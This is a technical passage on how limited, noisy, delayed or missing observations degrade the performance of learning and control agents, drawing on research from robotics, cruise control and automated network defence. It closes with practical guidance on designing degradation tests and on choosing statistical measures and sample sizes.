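Kandemir and Çelikok also prove that a loss of this order occurs in some environments. Their example is equivalent to a robot in one of two rooms that look the same to it. In room A, the left door leads out 1% of the time and the right door never does. In room B, the doors are swapped. After each failed attempt, the robot is in A or B with equal probability, and once it is out, it earns 1 at every remaining step. Everything the robot observes is equally likely in both rooms, so even with a long memory and clever reasoning, it picks the door that can lead out only half of the time.

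In this environment, every agent limited to the merged states loses at least 1/32 of the representation scale per episode, which is 0.03 for ten steps and 0.125 for twenty. The exact losses, from the formula in the proof, are larger. The robot loses 0.17 of an attainable 0.35 in ten steps and 0.79 of an attainable 1.62 in twenty, or about half in both cases. All of this loss is unavoidable in the sense defined above, and it recurs in every episode however long the robot trains.

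The result holds for this environment but not for every environment with the same scale. If the left door instead works 2% of the time in room A and 1% in room B, and the right door never works, η_P is still 0.02 and the scale is still 1 for ten steps and 4 for twenty. But a robot that can't tell the rooms apart takes the left door every time and loses nothing.

An agent with a coarser view also has less to learn because it has fewer cells, an advantage that the scale leaves out. In Kandemir and Çelikok's bounds, the loss from learning grows with the square root of both the number of episodes and the number of cells, while the loss from merging grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The coarser view can therefore do better in a short training run but worse in a long one.

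Agents that choose their own cells may also choose badly. Some learning methods judge a way of merging states by how well the agent can predict which cell it will land in next. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a case in which a merge that hides the right action scores better on this test than the correct one, and the agent can never discover the mistake from the data it goes on to collect. They don't estimate how common such cases are, but their example suggests that an agent's success at predicting its own observations is poor evidence that those observations are detailed enough.

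### Spending detail where actions differ

Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, separate two sources of error that the representation scale lumps together. Their bound applies to the largest gap, over all states, between the optimal value of the merged version and the true optimal value. It does not directly limit the reward that the policy loses when the agent uses it. The bound is

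gap ≤ (2ε_Γ + δ_Γ) / (1 − β)

where Γ stands for the division into cells and β is the discount factor, the same thing as γ above. ε_Γ measures variation in value: it is half the largest difference in true optimal value between two states in one cell. δ_Γ measures the cost of having to act alike throughout a cell. To find it, let each state in the cell choose its own best action and take the average result, then subtract the result of the best single action for the whole cell. Both calculations use the best single value per cell as the estimate of what comes later, and δ_Γ is the largest such difference over all cells.

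Suppose a cell contains two equally common states. In one, braking brings a future reward of 10 and holding speed brings 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Both states are worth 10 to an agent that can tell them apart, so the value doesn't vary within the cell and ε_Γ is 0. But an agent that can't tell them apart gets only 5 on average, whichever action it takes, so δ_Γ is 5.

Now suppose braking brings 10 and holding speed brings 8 in the first state, while braking brings 2 and holding speed brings 0 in the second. The states are worth 10 and 2, so ε_Γ is 4. Braking is best in both, so δ_Γ is 0 and merging them doesn't make this decision worse. The bound still allows a gap of 8/(1 − β), which is 160 at β = 0.95.

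Guan and colleagues turn this analysis into an algorithm that adjusts the cells while the agent learns. The algorithm divides a map into square cells, and can repeatedly split each cell into four. While the policy adapts to the current cells, the algorithm slowly estimates the action values of each cell and of the four quarters it might split into. It splits a cell if the best action value in any quarter exceeds the best action value of the whole cell by at least 3(1 − β)λ, where λ is a penalty per cell that the designer sets and the 3 appears because a split adds three cells. If the difference is below that threshold, it merges the four quarters back into one cell.

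They compare action values because two states can have the same value and still need different actions. But the rule is only a proxy for δ_Γ. In the first case above, the best value in either half is 10 − 5 = 5 higher than the best value in the whole cell. In the second case, it is 10 − 6 = 4 higher. At any threshold up to 4, the algorithm would split both cells, even though only the first contains states that need different actions.

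The algorithm still uses far fewer cells than there are states. It used 28 cells for a maze with 64 states and 232 for one with 1,024. On a maze with 256 states, it used 34 cells at λ = 10 and 55 at λ = 5. That maze was easy to compress because it was a 64-state maze drawn at double resolution, with two narrow corridors added. The agent used the corridors at λ = 5 but ignored them and took a longer route at λ = 10. In another navigation test, agents reached a 99% success rate before the map was fully refined, but they couldn't reach 60% when the map had fewer than a fifth as many cells as states.

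When Guan and colleagues moved the goal to the opposite corner of the same map, different details became useful for the task. The algorithm added detail around the new goal and removed it from areas that no longer needed it, though some unneeded detail remained near the old goal.

### Which detail matters

Detail matters when it separates states with different best actions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses this idea to choose which yes/no facts an agent should receive. Its smallest example has four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, with a reward at positions 1 and 3. An agent that learns only whether its position is even can stay at odd positions and move on from even ones, and it averages 9.5, the highest possible. An agent that learns only whether it is at position 3 averages 9.1, because it can't tell when it is at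 position 1, where it should also stay. Both agents receive one yes/no fact, so the difference comes from which fact they receive.

Raman and colleagues distinguish this condition from a stricter one, under which the agent must be able to separate any two states whose action values differ. They need the stricter condition to guarantee good performance. If merged states always share a best action, the best policy is still available and the unavoidable loss is zero, but a learning agent may well fail to find that policy and incur an avoidable loss. For example, braking is right in both the state worth 10 and the state worth 2, but an agent that values both at 6 may turn down a certain 5 elsewhere to take a road that leads to the state worth 2.

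The loss from merging states also depends on how often each state occurs. A car with no sensor can't tell a blocked road from a clear one, and the two need different actions. If obstacles are present 10% of the time, the car has to brake every time, which loses an average of 4.5 per decision. If they are present one time in a thousand, the best policy is never to brake, and the average loss is 0.1.

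This is one reason worst-case bounds rarely predict a measured drop. They use the largest difference between any two merged states, even if the agent almost never visits them. They also assume that errors do harm at every step and never cancel, and they count differences in value between states that need the same action. For the robot in the two rooms, the guarantees put the ten-step loss between 0.03 and 2, and the true figure is 0.17. An engineer can still rely on a representation scale close to zero to show that merging the states does little harm to an agent that plans well. A large scale doesn't show that the harm is large, so it is a reason to run a test.

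Nor does a smooth formula give any warning of a threshold, such as the level of detail below which some feedback-control systems suddenly fail.

The measured drop can also be larger than the bound, because all these results concern the best policy for the merged states or one that a well-behaved learning method would reach. A trained network given unfamiliar, blurred images may do much worse than the best policy for those images. The car that follows its 60/40 sensor loses 5.8, and a theorem about the best use of that sensor could explain at most 4.5 of that loss.

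## When performance falls gradually and when it falls suddenly

A mistake can do more lasting harm when an agent acts repeatedly than when it acts once, because each action changes the state the agent faces next and sometimes what it can observe. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from tests of programs that defend a computer network. One defence disconnected a suspect machine from the rest of the network. This also stopped the machine's alerts from reaching the monitoring server, so the defender learned nothing more about the machine, even if the original alert had been false. The researchers then changed the action to let alerts through.

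Whether errors build up depends largely on whether the system corrects itself. A hanging pendulum comes back to rest after a push even if nobody is watching it, but a broom balanced upright on a palm tips further the longer the person holding it looks away. They can look away briefly without harm, but after a second or two the broom has tipped too far to recover.

A one-line model covers both cases:

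x′ = a·x + u + w

Here x is the deviation from the target, x′ is the deviation one step later, u is the agent's correction, and w is a random disturbance with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Uncorrected deviations die out if a is below 1 and grow if a is above 1, in which case engineers call the system unstable. The examples below use a = 1.5 unless otherwise stated.

Real corrections have a maximum size, U. Ignoring further disturbances, a deviation above U/(a − 1), which is 2U here, keeps growing even under full correction. The agent can recover from a bad observation until the deviation passes that limit, after which even a perfect view of the broom doesn't help.

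### How many observations can go missing

Now let the agent make corrections of any size, and suppose that an exact observation of x arrives with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The agent knows its own corrections, so the error in its estimate comes only from disturbances since the last observation. If that observation is s steps old, the expected squared error is

1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ˢ⁻² = (a²ˢ − 1) / (a² − 1)

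The probability that the latest observation is exactly s steps old is p(1 − p)ˢ. Each further step of age multiplies the squared error by about a² and the probability by 1 − p. The average over all ages is finite only if a²(1 − p) is below 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.5 the threshold is 0.556, so the agent needs more than about 56% of its observations. This derivation follows Park and Sahai's *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* (2013), where a = 2 and the threshold is 75%. Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues proved in 2004 that linear systems of this kind have such a threshold, but could calculate it only in special cases. In *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010), Mo and Sinopoli extended the formula to most systems with several varying quantities by replacing a with the fastest growth factor.

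Adding up the series gives an average squared error of (1 − p) / (1 − a²(1 − p)). The table compares an unstable system with a stable one.

| Observations that arrive | Average squared error, a = 1.5 | Average squared error, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.59 |
| 56% | 44 | 0.68 |
| 50% | no limit | 0.84 |
| 0% | no limit | 5.3 |

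In the unstable system, losing the first 30% of observations raises the squared error to 0.92, which is less than a single disturbance adds. Reducing the share of observations received from 60% to 56% multiplies the error by eleven. The stable system has no such threshold because old errors die out by themselves, and even an agent that receives no observations has a squared error of only 5.3. These figures measure error in the agent's estimate of the deviation, but they affect the deviation too, because when the agent cancels the deviation it has estimated, the error in that estimate remains.

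An agent whose average uncertainty is infinite can still track its environment well most of the time. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009) proved in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that the agent's uncertainty settles into a steady distribution at any arrival rate above zero, although below the threshold that distribution may have no finite average. At an arrival rate of 50%, the latest observation is at most four steps old 97% of the time, and the typical error is then below 4.5. But on about one step in a thousand, the latest observation is at least ten steps old and the typical error is above 50. One such gap is enough to make the agent drop the broom, and a short test could easily miss it.

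A noisier sensor makes the estimate worse at every arrival rate, but Mo and Sinopoli proved that the amount of noise does not affect the threshold.

The timing of the losses matters a great deal. A camera facing the sun loses many frames in a row, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that after one lost observation, the next is also lost half of the time. Each extra step then makes a gap half as likely but multiplies the squared error by 2.25, so the average squared error grows without limit even if 95% of all observations arrive. A tester who reports only the overall share of lost frames leaves out the probability that one loss follows another, which determines whether the average error stays bounded.

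A system can also need more observations than its growth rate suggests. In Mo and Sinopoli's example, two deviations both double at every step, one of them also changing sign, and the sensor reports only their sum. The simple formula gives a threshold of 75%. But the agent needs one reading from an even step and one from an odd step to tell the two deviations apart, which raises the threshold to 15/16, or about 94%. Park and Sahai show that taking the readings at slightly irregular times is enough to bring it back to 75%.

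### Coarse observations and late ones

Suppose instead that every observation arrives, but each contains only a few bits. The range of values that x might have stretches by a factor a at each step, and a message of R bits can divide that range into at most 2ᴿ parts. The range stays bounded only if 2ᴿ is greater than a, so the agent needs

R > log₂ a

bits per step, or about 0.58 for a = 1.5. This is the *data-rate theorem*, which Park and Sahai credit to Baillieul and to Tatikonda and colleagues. Some arithmetic with yes/no answers, worth one bit each, makes it plausible. With one answer every two steps, the range grows by 1.5² = 2.25 and the answer only halves it, so the agent gradually loses track. With three answers every five steps, the range grows by 1.5⁵ = 7.6 and the answers divide it by 8, which is just enough.

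The 0.58 bits and the 56% above are close only by coincidence. For a = 4, the agent needs 94% of its observations if they are exact, and two bits per step if they are coarse. In a stable system, the logarithm is negative and the agent can keep x bounded with no bits. The theorem also assumes an ideal sensor that concentrates its detail wherever the agent is currently unsure. A camera with fixed pixels can't do that, so it will need more bits. Coarsening can therefore cause a sudden failure too, which the smooth bounds for merged states don't show.

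A fixed delay has no threshold in this model, but the error grows quickly as the delay gets longer. If every observation arrives s steps late, the squared error is again (a²ˢ − 1)/(a² − 1), which is 1 for a delay of one step, 3.25 for two, 8.3 for three and 19.7 for four. Each extra step more than doubles it. If corrections have a maximum size, an error of this kind can push the system so far off that no correction can bring it back, so for a real machine there is a limit to how long the delay can be before control fails.

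Those figures assume that the agent knows how old its observations are. If it mistakes a one-step-old deviation for the current one and tries to cancel it completely, it corrects too late and too strongly. The deviation then oscillates and grows by about 22% per step. A smaller correction, between 0.5 and 1 times the reported deviation, keeps the deviation bounded with the same stale observations. The agent can therefore avoid this loss without better observations, although the failure looks the same as one caused by too little information.

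### Cruise control with dropped detections

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. It models only the perception errors, not the camera or the neural network that produces them. Detection of the car ahead switches on and off at random, at fixed average rates. The controller receives the distance and relative speed with some random noise while detection is on, but only a noisier relative speed while it is off.

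The analysis looks for a penalty on the car's distance and speed errors that falls on average whichever mode the car is in. In symbols, the car is stable if there are positive-definite matrices P₁ and P₀, one for each mode, such that for each mode i

AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼPⱼ < 0

Aᵢ describes how the errors change under the controller in mode i, and qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from mode i to mode j. qᵢᵢ is minus the total rate of leaving mode i. The first two terms give the change in the penalty while the mode lasts, and the sum adds the effect of switching. Yan and colleagues prove that any car that meets the condition is stable, meaning that the average squared error stays bounded.

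For example, suppose a one-dimensional error shrinks at a rate of 100% per second while the car's detection works and grows at the same rate while it is off, and that gaps in detection last a quarter of a second on average. The condition then holds if fewer than two gaps begin per second of working detection. At that limit, the car is without detection only a third of the time.

If the condition holds, the long-run average of the squared errors is at most

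γ₃c₁ / (γ₁γ₂)

where c₁ measures how much noise the controller passes on to the car's motion, γ₁ how fast the penalty falls, and γ₂ and γ₃ the smallest and largest weights that the matrices P give to an error. Noise enters only through c₁. Twice the noise means four times the bound on the squared error, or twice the bound on the error itself. The switching rates are part of the stability condition, so if detection drops out too often the guarantee disappears altogether. Noise is again the gradual problem and missing observations the sudden one.

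Yan and colleagues simulated their own controller and three common alternatives: a rule-based controller, a standard model of human drivers and a learning-based controller. With detection off for about 11% of the time, all four kept the car under control behind a leader driving at constant speed. When the leader kept speeding up and slowing down, the rule-based controller and the driver model did markedly worse. The researchers then made detection drop out six times as often, leaving it off for about 43% of the time. Their own controller stayed stable, but the other three failed, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. The researchers tested nothing between 11% and 43%, so the results don't show at what level the three began to fail.

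The successful controller uses different settings for the two modes, so it needs a signal at every moment showing whether detection has dropped out. A real car would have to work this out for itself, and NHTSA doubts that Tesla's system can do so in glare. Designing the controller also requires knowing the switching rates in advance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may change with the weather and the light, and that their model leaves out systematic error.

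### A measured curve from a ship's network

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024; first presented in 2023) reports a whole degradation curve. It uses a simulation of the network that controls a ship's machinery. An attacker infects one device and tries to reach the propulsion or the cooling plant. Two trained defenders can isolate a device, clean it, return it to service or wait. They win if they clear the whole network within 50 steps, lose if the attacker reaches critical equipment, and otherwise draw.

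The defenders depend on alerts. The researchers varied the probability that an alert gets through and trained new defenders for each value. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

| Alert probability | Average score | Possible share of wins | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.496 | 0–50% | 50.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.493 | 0–49% | 49.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.546 | 9–55% | 43.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.791 | 58–79% | 23.0 |
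| 0.75 | 0.977 | 95.4–97.7% | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 99.2–99.6% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 99.9–99.95% | 3.3 |

The third column follows from the scoring. A score of 0.977 could come from 97.7% wins and 2.3% losses, or from 95.4% wins and 4.6% draws. Wilson and colleagues write that their defenders won over 97.5% of episodes at this level, but the average score alone doesn't show that.

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. When the alert probability is high, the defenders can miss an alert and still catch the infection, because it sets off another when it spreads. At a probability of 0.75, two alerts in a row fail only one time in sixteen. In the middle of the range, missed alerts start to compound. Each infected device can spread the infection independently, so defenders who respond late face several infected devices instead of one, and may clean them up more slowly than the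 attacker advances. When the probability is low, almost every episode runs for the full 50 steps and ends in a draw, because the defenders can keep the attacker from reaching critical equipment but don't know enough to clear the network. The score levels off here because a defender that never wins still gets about half marks.

An average can also make a sudden failure look gradual. The figures at 0.5 would fit a mixture of 58% wins, each in under four steps, and 42% draws that last all 50 steps. Other mixtures are possible, but in this one the defenders either remove the infection quickly or never remove it.

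Episode length worsens before the score does. When the alert probability drops from 1 to 0.75, the score falls by about 2%, while the average episode becomes 79% longer. Someone setting a limit from the score alone would see little reason for concern at 0.75, although the defenders have already lost much of their margin.

Each set of defenders trained with the alerts it would later receive, so the curve leaves out the extra loss when an agent's alerts become less reliable after training. It also leaves out false alerts, which are a large part of the problem in practice.

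### What false alerts cost

Nyberg and Johnson (2023), in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, varied missed and false alerts together. They compared learned defenders, trained separately at each combination of error rates, with a simple rule that activates a defence whenever an alert calls for it. The rule's performance fell quickly as more alerts went missing, since it never acts without one. The learned defenders handled missing alerts much better. False alerts lowered the performance of both. The attacker still captured few targets from the learned defenders at any error rate, so these defenders' losses came mostly from needless defence.

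Nyberg and colleagues tested this in 2026 on a network of 37 virtual machines, using two-hour attacks by an automated tool. In some runs, simulated office workers sent emails and opened files, which raised the rate of false alerts from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step for each type of attack step. The defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic, but they incurred a penalty for the lost service for as long as the measure lasted. The table shows the average total penalty per attack, so lower is better.

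| Defender | Direct attacker, no office workers | Direct attacker, office workers | Exploring attacker, office workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, clean alerts in training | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, 1% alert errors in training | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, the office workers' false alerts raised the total cost by 80% to 109%, depending on the defender. For the simple rule and the defender trained on clean alerts, the cost of the defensive measures slightly more than doubled, roughly in line with the number of false alerts. Two points are too few to establish a curve, but the loss looks gradual, with each false alert adding its own cost. Against the exploring attacker, the office workers changed the total cost by only 5% to 14%, possibly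 because that attacker's constant scanning was already setting off alerts on the same machines.

Training with 1% of alerts wrong made the learned defender more patient and cut its costs by more than half against the direct attacker when office workers were present. Doing nothing would still have led to lower costs than any of the automated defenders in that case. Only five people were tested, but they did far better than the software against the exploring attacker and about as well as doing nothing against the direct one. They were best at ignoring false alerts.

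The study also includes an unplanned case of omission. The machine where the attacker started was meant to send alerts, but a technical mistake left it without the software to do so, and nobody noticed until the evaluation was over.

### When the comparison itself is off

*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) found that unreliable alerts made a network defender only slightly worse, but its comparison understates the loss. The paper describes defenders trained for a public competition in a simulated network. The best one scored −57.1 with unreliable alerts, where 0 is perfect. A defender that had no alert errors and knew which attacker it faced scored −54.7. Against an attacker that always took the same route, the defender with unreliable alerts scored higher. Wolk and colleagues explain that such an attacker is easy to anticipate, which is reasonable, because an agent that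 can predict the state needs less information about it. But an agent that makes the best use of better information can't do worse with it, so the defender with full information scored lower than it could have. Wolk and colleagues trained that defender mostly on default settings, whereas they built their best one by combining dozens of models.

A change in timing can have the opposite effect. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained a defender in a simulation where it moved before the attacker in each round, and it scored −17. When the attacker moved first, the same defender scored −73, probably because it now had to act on a view from before the attacker's latest move. A defender trained for that order scored −16, so almost all of the drop was avoidable.

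McFadden and colleagues also found that 40 of the 66 papers they reviewed on reinforcement learning for security ignored the agent's incomplete view or only partly dealt with it. This matters even in small problems. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025), whose simplest model has three states, notes that detection errors dramatically change the structure of the best policy.

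The score can also be too coarse. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, note that simulators usually report the state of the network only at the end of each step. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender recovers it within the same step, neither the defender's observation nor its score includes the break-in. They instead count the most machines compromised at any one time during the step. In their example, this gives three machines, while the usual count gives two.

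## Designing a degradation test

A degradation test compares how well an agent acts on good observations with how well it acts on poorer ones, while everything else stays the same. Keeping everything else the same is the hard part. Wolk and colleagues, for example, tuned their network defenders unevenly.

The running example here is a warehouse robot that fetches boxes and shares the aisles with people.

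### Task and reference condition

The tester first writes down the robot's task, its time limit, the actions it can take and what counts as success. The actions should include stopping and calling for help. Otherwise a robot that recognises a useless camera image has no better option than to drive on, and it gets the same score as a robot that doesn't notice the problem.

The reference condition can be the true state, supplied by a simulator or a set of tracking cameras, or the readings from the robot's own sensors in good conditions. A developer choosing between a better camera and better planning software needs the true state, because the comparison then includes all the performance lost to imperfect perception. To find out whether the robot can work in a dusty hall, a manager needs to compare its performance there with its performance using the same sensors in good conditions.

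A blind condition, in which the agent gets none of the information under test, is worth adding because it takes little extra work and shows whether the agent needs that information. In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) tested simulated robots that send each other messages. In a navigation task, the robots reached 96.7% of their waypoints with messages and 3.6% without, so they relied heavily on the messages. In a perception task, they scored 95.8 out of 100 either way. The perception score also stayed flat when messages went missing, but that isn't evidence of robustness because the robots didn't need the messages.

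### Choosing the faults

The best source of faults to test is a log of what has gone wrong in use. For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) went through records of people working with language-model agents and picked the kinds of noise that were both common and damaging. The tool noise included failed calls, truncated replies, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant padding. For the robot, the equivalent would be maintenance records and the camera frames from just before each emergency stop. Logs omit faults that nobody noticed, so the tester should add a few from the sensor's data sheet.

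Each fault then needs an exact operation on the agent's input.

| Fault | Operation | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | Shrink each image, then enlarge it to its original size | Pixels across a person 10 metres away |
| Merged categories | Replace "person", "forklift" and "trolley" with "obstacle" | Number of categories left |
| Random flips | Reverse each "aisle clear" or "aisle blocked" report with probability q | q |
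| Dropped items | Delete each detected object with probability p, either frame by frame or for several frames in a row | Share deleted and average length of a gap |
| False items | Insert detections copied from false alarms in the logs | False detections per minute |
| Delay | Deliver the observation from d milliseconds ago | d |
| Fixed offset | Shift every position by the same distance in the same direction | Centimetres |

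Several of these degradations involve a choice that affects the result. Shrinking and re-enlarging the image, as *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) does, keeps it at the network's input size. A merged category should have a label from the agent's training, or the test will partly measure its reaction to an unfamiliar word. When delaying observations, the tester has to decide whether to keep the original timestamps, because an agent can allow for the delay if it has the age of its data.

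Losses that come in bursts need their own runs. Bansal and Gangwani dropped 40% of messages in a navigation task and tried sending every message twice. This raised completion from 55% to 86% when the losses were independent, but only from 58% to 68% when they came in bursts, because a burst usually removed both copies.

Invented noise also tends to be simpler than a real detector's errors. Jittering every detected object independently is easy, but a real detector may miss the same half-hidden person in frame after frame. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a model that takes a true traffic scene and generates the detections, including mistakes, that a particular detector would output. It imitated the detector's errors more accurately than earlier error models did, but training it requires collecting enough of the detector's real mistakes.

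### Setting the severities

The severity of each degradation should be given in units that someone on site can measure, such as milliseconds of delay, metres of visibility or the share of alerts lost. The manager of a dusty hall can then measure the visibility there and look up that value on the curve of performance against severity.

The detector's accuracy score makes a poor scale for degradation because many perception errors have no effect on what the agent does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) splits each error into a planning-critical part, which can change the chosen action, and a planning-invariant part, which can't. In its example of a misplaced traffic cone, only a third of the error was planning-critical. Conversely, *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found errors that looked benign on the usual perception scores but still made the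 driving software fail.

*Trustworthy Visual Predicates* uses six levels of degradation, including the clean reference, and Bansal and Gangwani use eleven, counted the same way. Where the levels lie matters more than how many there are. The two levels that Yan and colleagues chose were too far apart to show where three of their cruise controllers began to fail. A rough sweep from no degradation to total loss of detail will show where performance falls fastest, and the tester can then add levels there.

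The tester should also log what the agent received, because the nominal severity of a degradation can be misleading. In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that plans by predicting the results of its actions. In one condition, they dropped each new camera frame with 40% probability and repeated the last good one. A repeated frame reached the planner in 46 of the 50 tasks, but the planner's latest frame was out of date in only 21. The planner depended heavily on that latest frame. Making only an older frame stale typically left the plan that had been best on clean input in first place among 300 candidates, while making the latest frame stale typically dropped it to 19th.

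### Checking that the task can still be solved

If a fault removes information that the task requires, every agent fails, and the test can't separate good agents from bad ones. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model generate noise and tuned its instructions to do as much damage as possible to one strong agent while keeping the task solvable. They then used the same instructions for every agent in the study. This is fair to the agents, but noise tuned to do damage is worse than the same kinds of fault in ordinary use, so the drop in performance probably overstates what a typical user would see.

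A simple check is to give the degraded input to a person, or to the best policy available, and see whether they ever succeed.

A robot may still be able to act correctly when it can't complete its task. If dust is so thick that no camera could show a person, the robot can't fetch the box, but it can stop. It is better to keep such trials in the test, because they are the ones where stopping matters most, and to score them on whether the robot stopped safely and report them separately.

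### As trained, or retrained

Testing the agent as trained shows an operator what to expect if a robot already at work develops a fault. A designer can instead retrain the agent at each severity to find out what a robot could achieve with a permanently poorer sensor, such as a cheaper camera. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) used retraining, with a separate network defender for each of 15 combinations of false and missed alerts. Wilson and colleagues also used retraining for their ship's network.

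Testing the robot both as trained and after retraining in dust is more informative than doing either alone. Suppose that the robot completes 95% of its jobs in clear air, 60% in dust as trained, and 82% in dust after retraining. Unfamiliarity with dusty images then accounts for about 22 of the 35 percentage points lost. The other 13 are due to missing information or imperfect training.

Performance also varies by chance between training runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trained at least 15 agents with each of two methods because this variation was so large. If testers retrain only one agent at each severity, a bump in the curve may only reflect one bad training run. Most testers can't retrain a large language model, but they can tell it in its instructions which tool is unreliable and measure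 how much of the lost performance this recovers.

### Matched trials

Each scene should run once in the reference condition and once at each severity, with the same starting positions and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The fault should have its own seed, because if it shares one with the simulator, deleting an object changes every later random event, such as which routes people walk. The runs will still diverge once the robot acts differently, but that divergence is part of the effect being tested.

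On real hardware, the tester can't replay the same seed but can restore the starting positions and alternate reference runs with degraded ones, so that a draining battery or changing daylight affects both equally. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot ran continuously.

### What to measure

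Suppose that two robots complete these shares of their jobs as the delay in their observations grows. The numbers are invented.

| Delay | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| 100 ms | 89% | 58% |
| 200 ms | 86% | 55% |
| 300 ms | 78% | 50% |
| 400 ms | 20% | 45% |

Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for a job that ends in a safe stop and 100 for a collision. In 100 jobs at 300 ms, A has 21 safe stops and one collision, and B has 50 safe stops.

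| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at 300 ms | 12 points | 10 points | B |
| Retained performance at 300 ms | 87% | 83% | A |
| Area under the curve, as an average | 77% | 54% | A |
| Worst case | 20% | 45% | B |
| Harm per 100 jobs at 300 ms | 121 | 50 | B |

The drop in percentage points favours B partly because B's score had less room to fall. Retained performance corrects for the starting level but doesn't show how low it was, so it means little without the reference score. Bansal and Gangwani's robots without messages retained 100% of their performance under every fault, but they reached only 3.6% of the waypoints even without faults.

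The area under the curve averages over the tested range, so it almost completely hides A's collapse at 400 ms. It also depends on where the tester stops. Dropping the last row raises A's average from 77% to 86%. The worst-case score shows the collapse, but it also depends on the range tested, and the lowest of many noisy scores is probably low partly by chance.

Harm weighted by severity is the measure closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to estimate. After one collision in 100 jobs, A's true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, and its harm score depends almost entirely on that rate. It takes about 300 collision-free jobs to show with 95% confidence that collisions happen in fewer than 1% of jobs.

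An agent can also succeed by luck after acting on nonsense. Wang and colleagues guard against this by counting a success only if the result was right and every step was valid. This measure gives no credit to an agent that follows a misleading reply, notices and recovers, although recovery is a useful skill. Somebody also has to judge the steps, and if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, a flawless run of 30 steps has a 26% chance of being marked a failure.

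Some benchmarks for language-model agents count a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds. With three independent attempts, a drop in per-attempt success from 90% to 70% lowers the pass rate only from 99.9% to 97.3%. *RealGUINoise* (2026), which tests agents that operate apps through the screen, reports an action difference rate alongside such a pass rate. If an agent's actions change a lot while its pass rate stays steady, it may be recovering from its mistakes and may have little margin for more.

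For these reasons it is best to publish the whole curve. Bansal and Gangwani recommend reporting at least one full curve, the clean score, the drop under three or more faults, and any changes in the agents' ranking.

### How many trials

A test with few trials gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Near a 90% success rate, the 95% confidence interval is about ±19 points after 10 trials and ±6 after 100, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots. Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%.

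Suppose that the robot succeeds 90% of the time in the reference condition and 80% in dust. The usual standard is 5% significance (if there were no real difference, the test would report one 5% of the time) and 80% power (if the difference is real, the test will find it 80% of the time). With independent trials, the number needed in each condition is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

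where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. For 90% and 80% this gives 199, or about 200 trials per condition. The same gap in the middle of the scale takes more: *Physical AI* gives 356 for 60% against 70%. A fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800.

Matched trials can reduce these numbers a great deal. Suppose that 100 scenes turn out as follows.

| | Succeeds in dust | Fails in dust |
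|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the reference condition | 78 | 12 |
| Fails in the reference condition | 2 | 8 |

The success rates are again 90% and 80%. The 86 scenes with the same result in both conditions carry no information about which condition is better. McNemar's test uses only the 14 others, the *discordant* pairs, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

z = (12 − 2) / √(12 + 2) = 2.67

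A result this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Treating the matched runs as two separate groups of 100 would raise that figure to 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They recommend the mid-p version, which kept the false alarm rate below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried, and advise against the traditional exact version because it misses too many real differences.

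The number of pairs needed depends on ψ, the share that are discordant. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a formula from medical testing, here with the same significance and power and with Δ for the difference in success rates:

N = [1.96·ψ + 0.84·√(ψ² − ¼Δ²(3 + ψ))]² / (ψΔ²)

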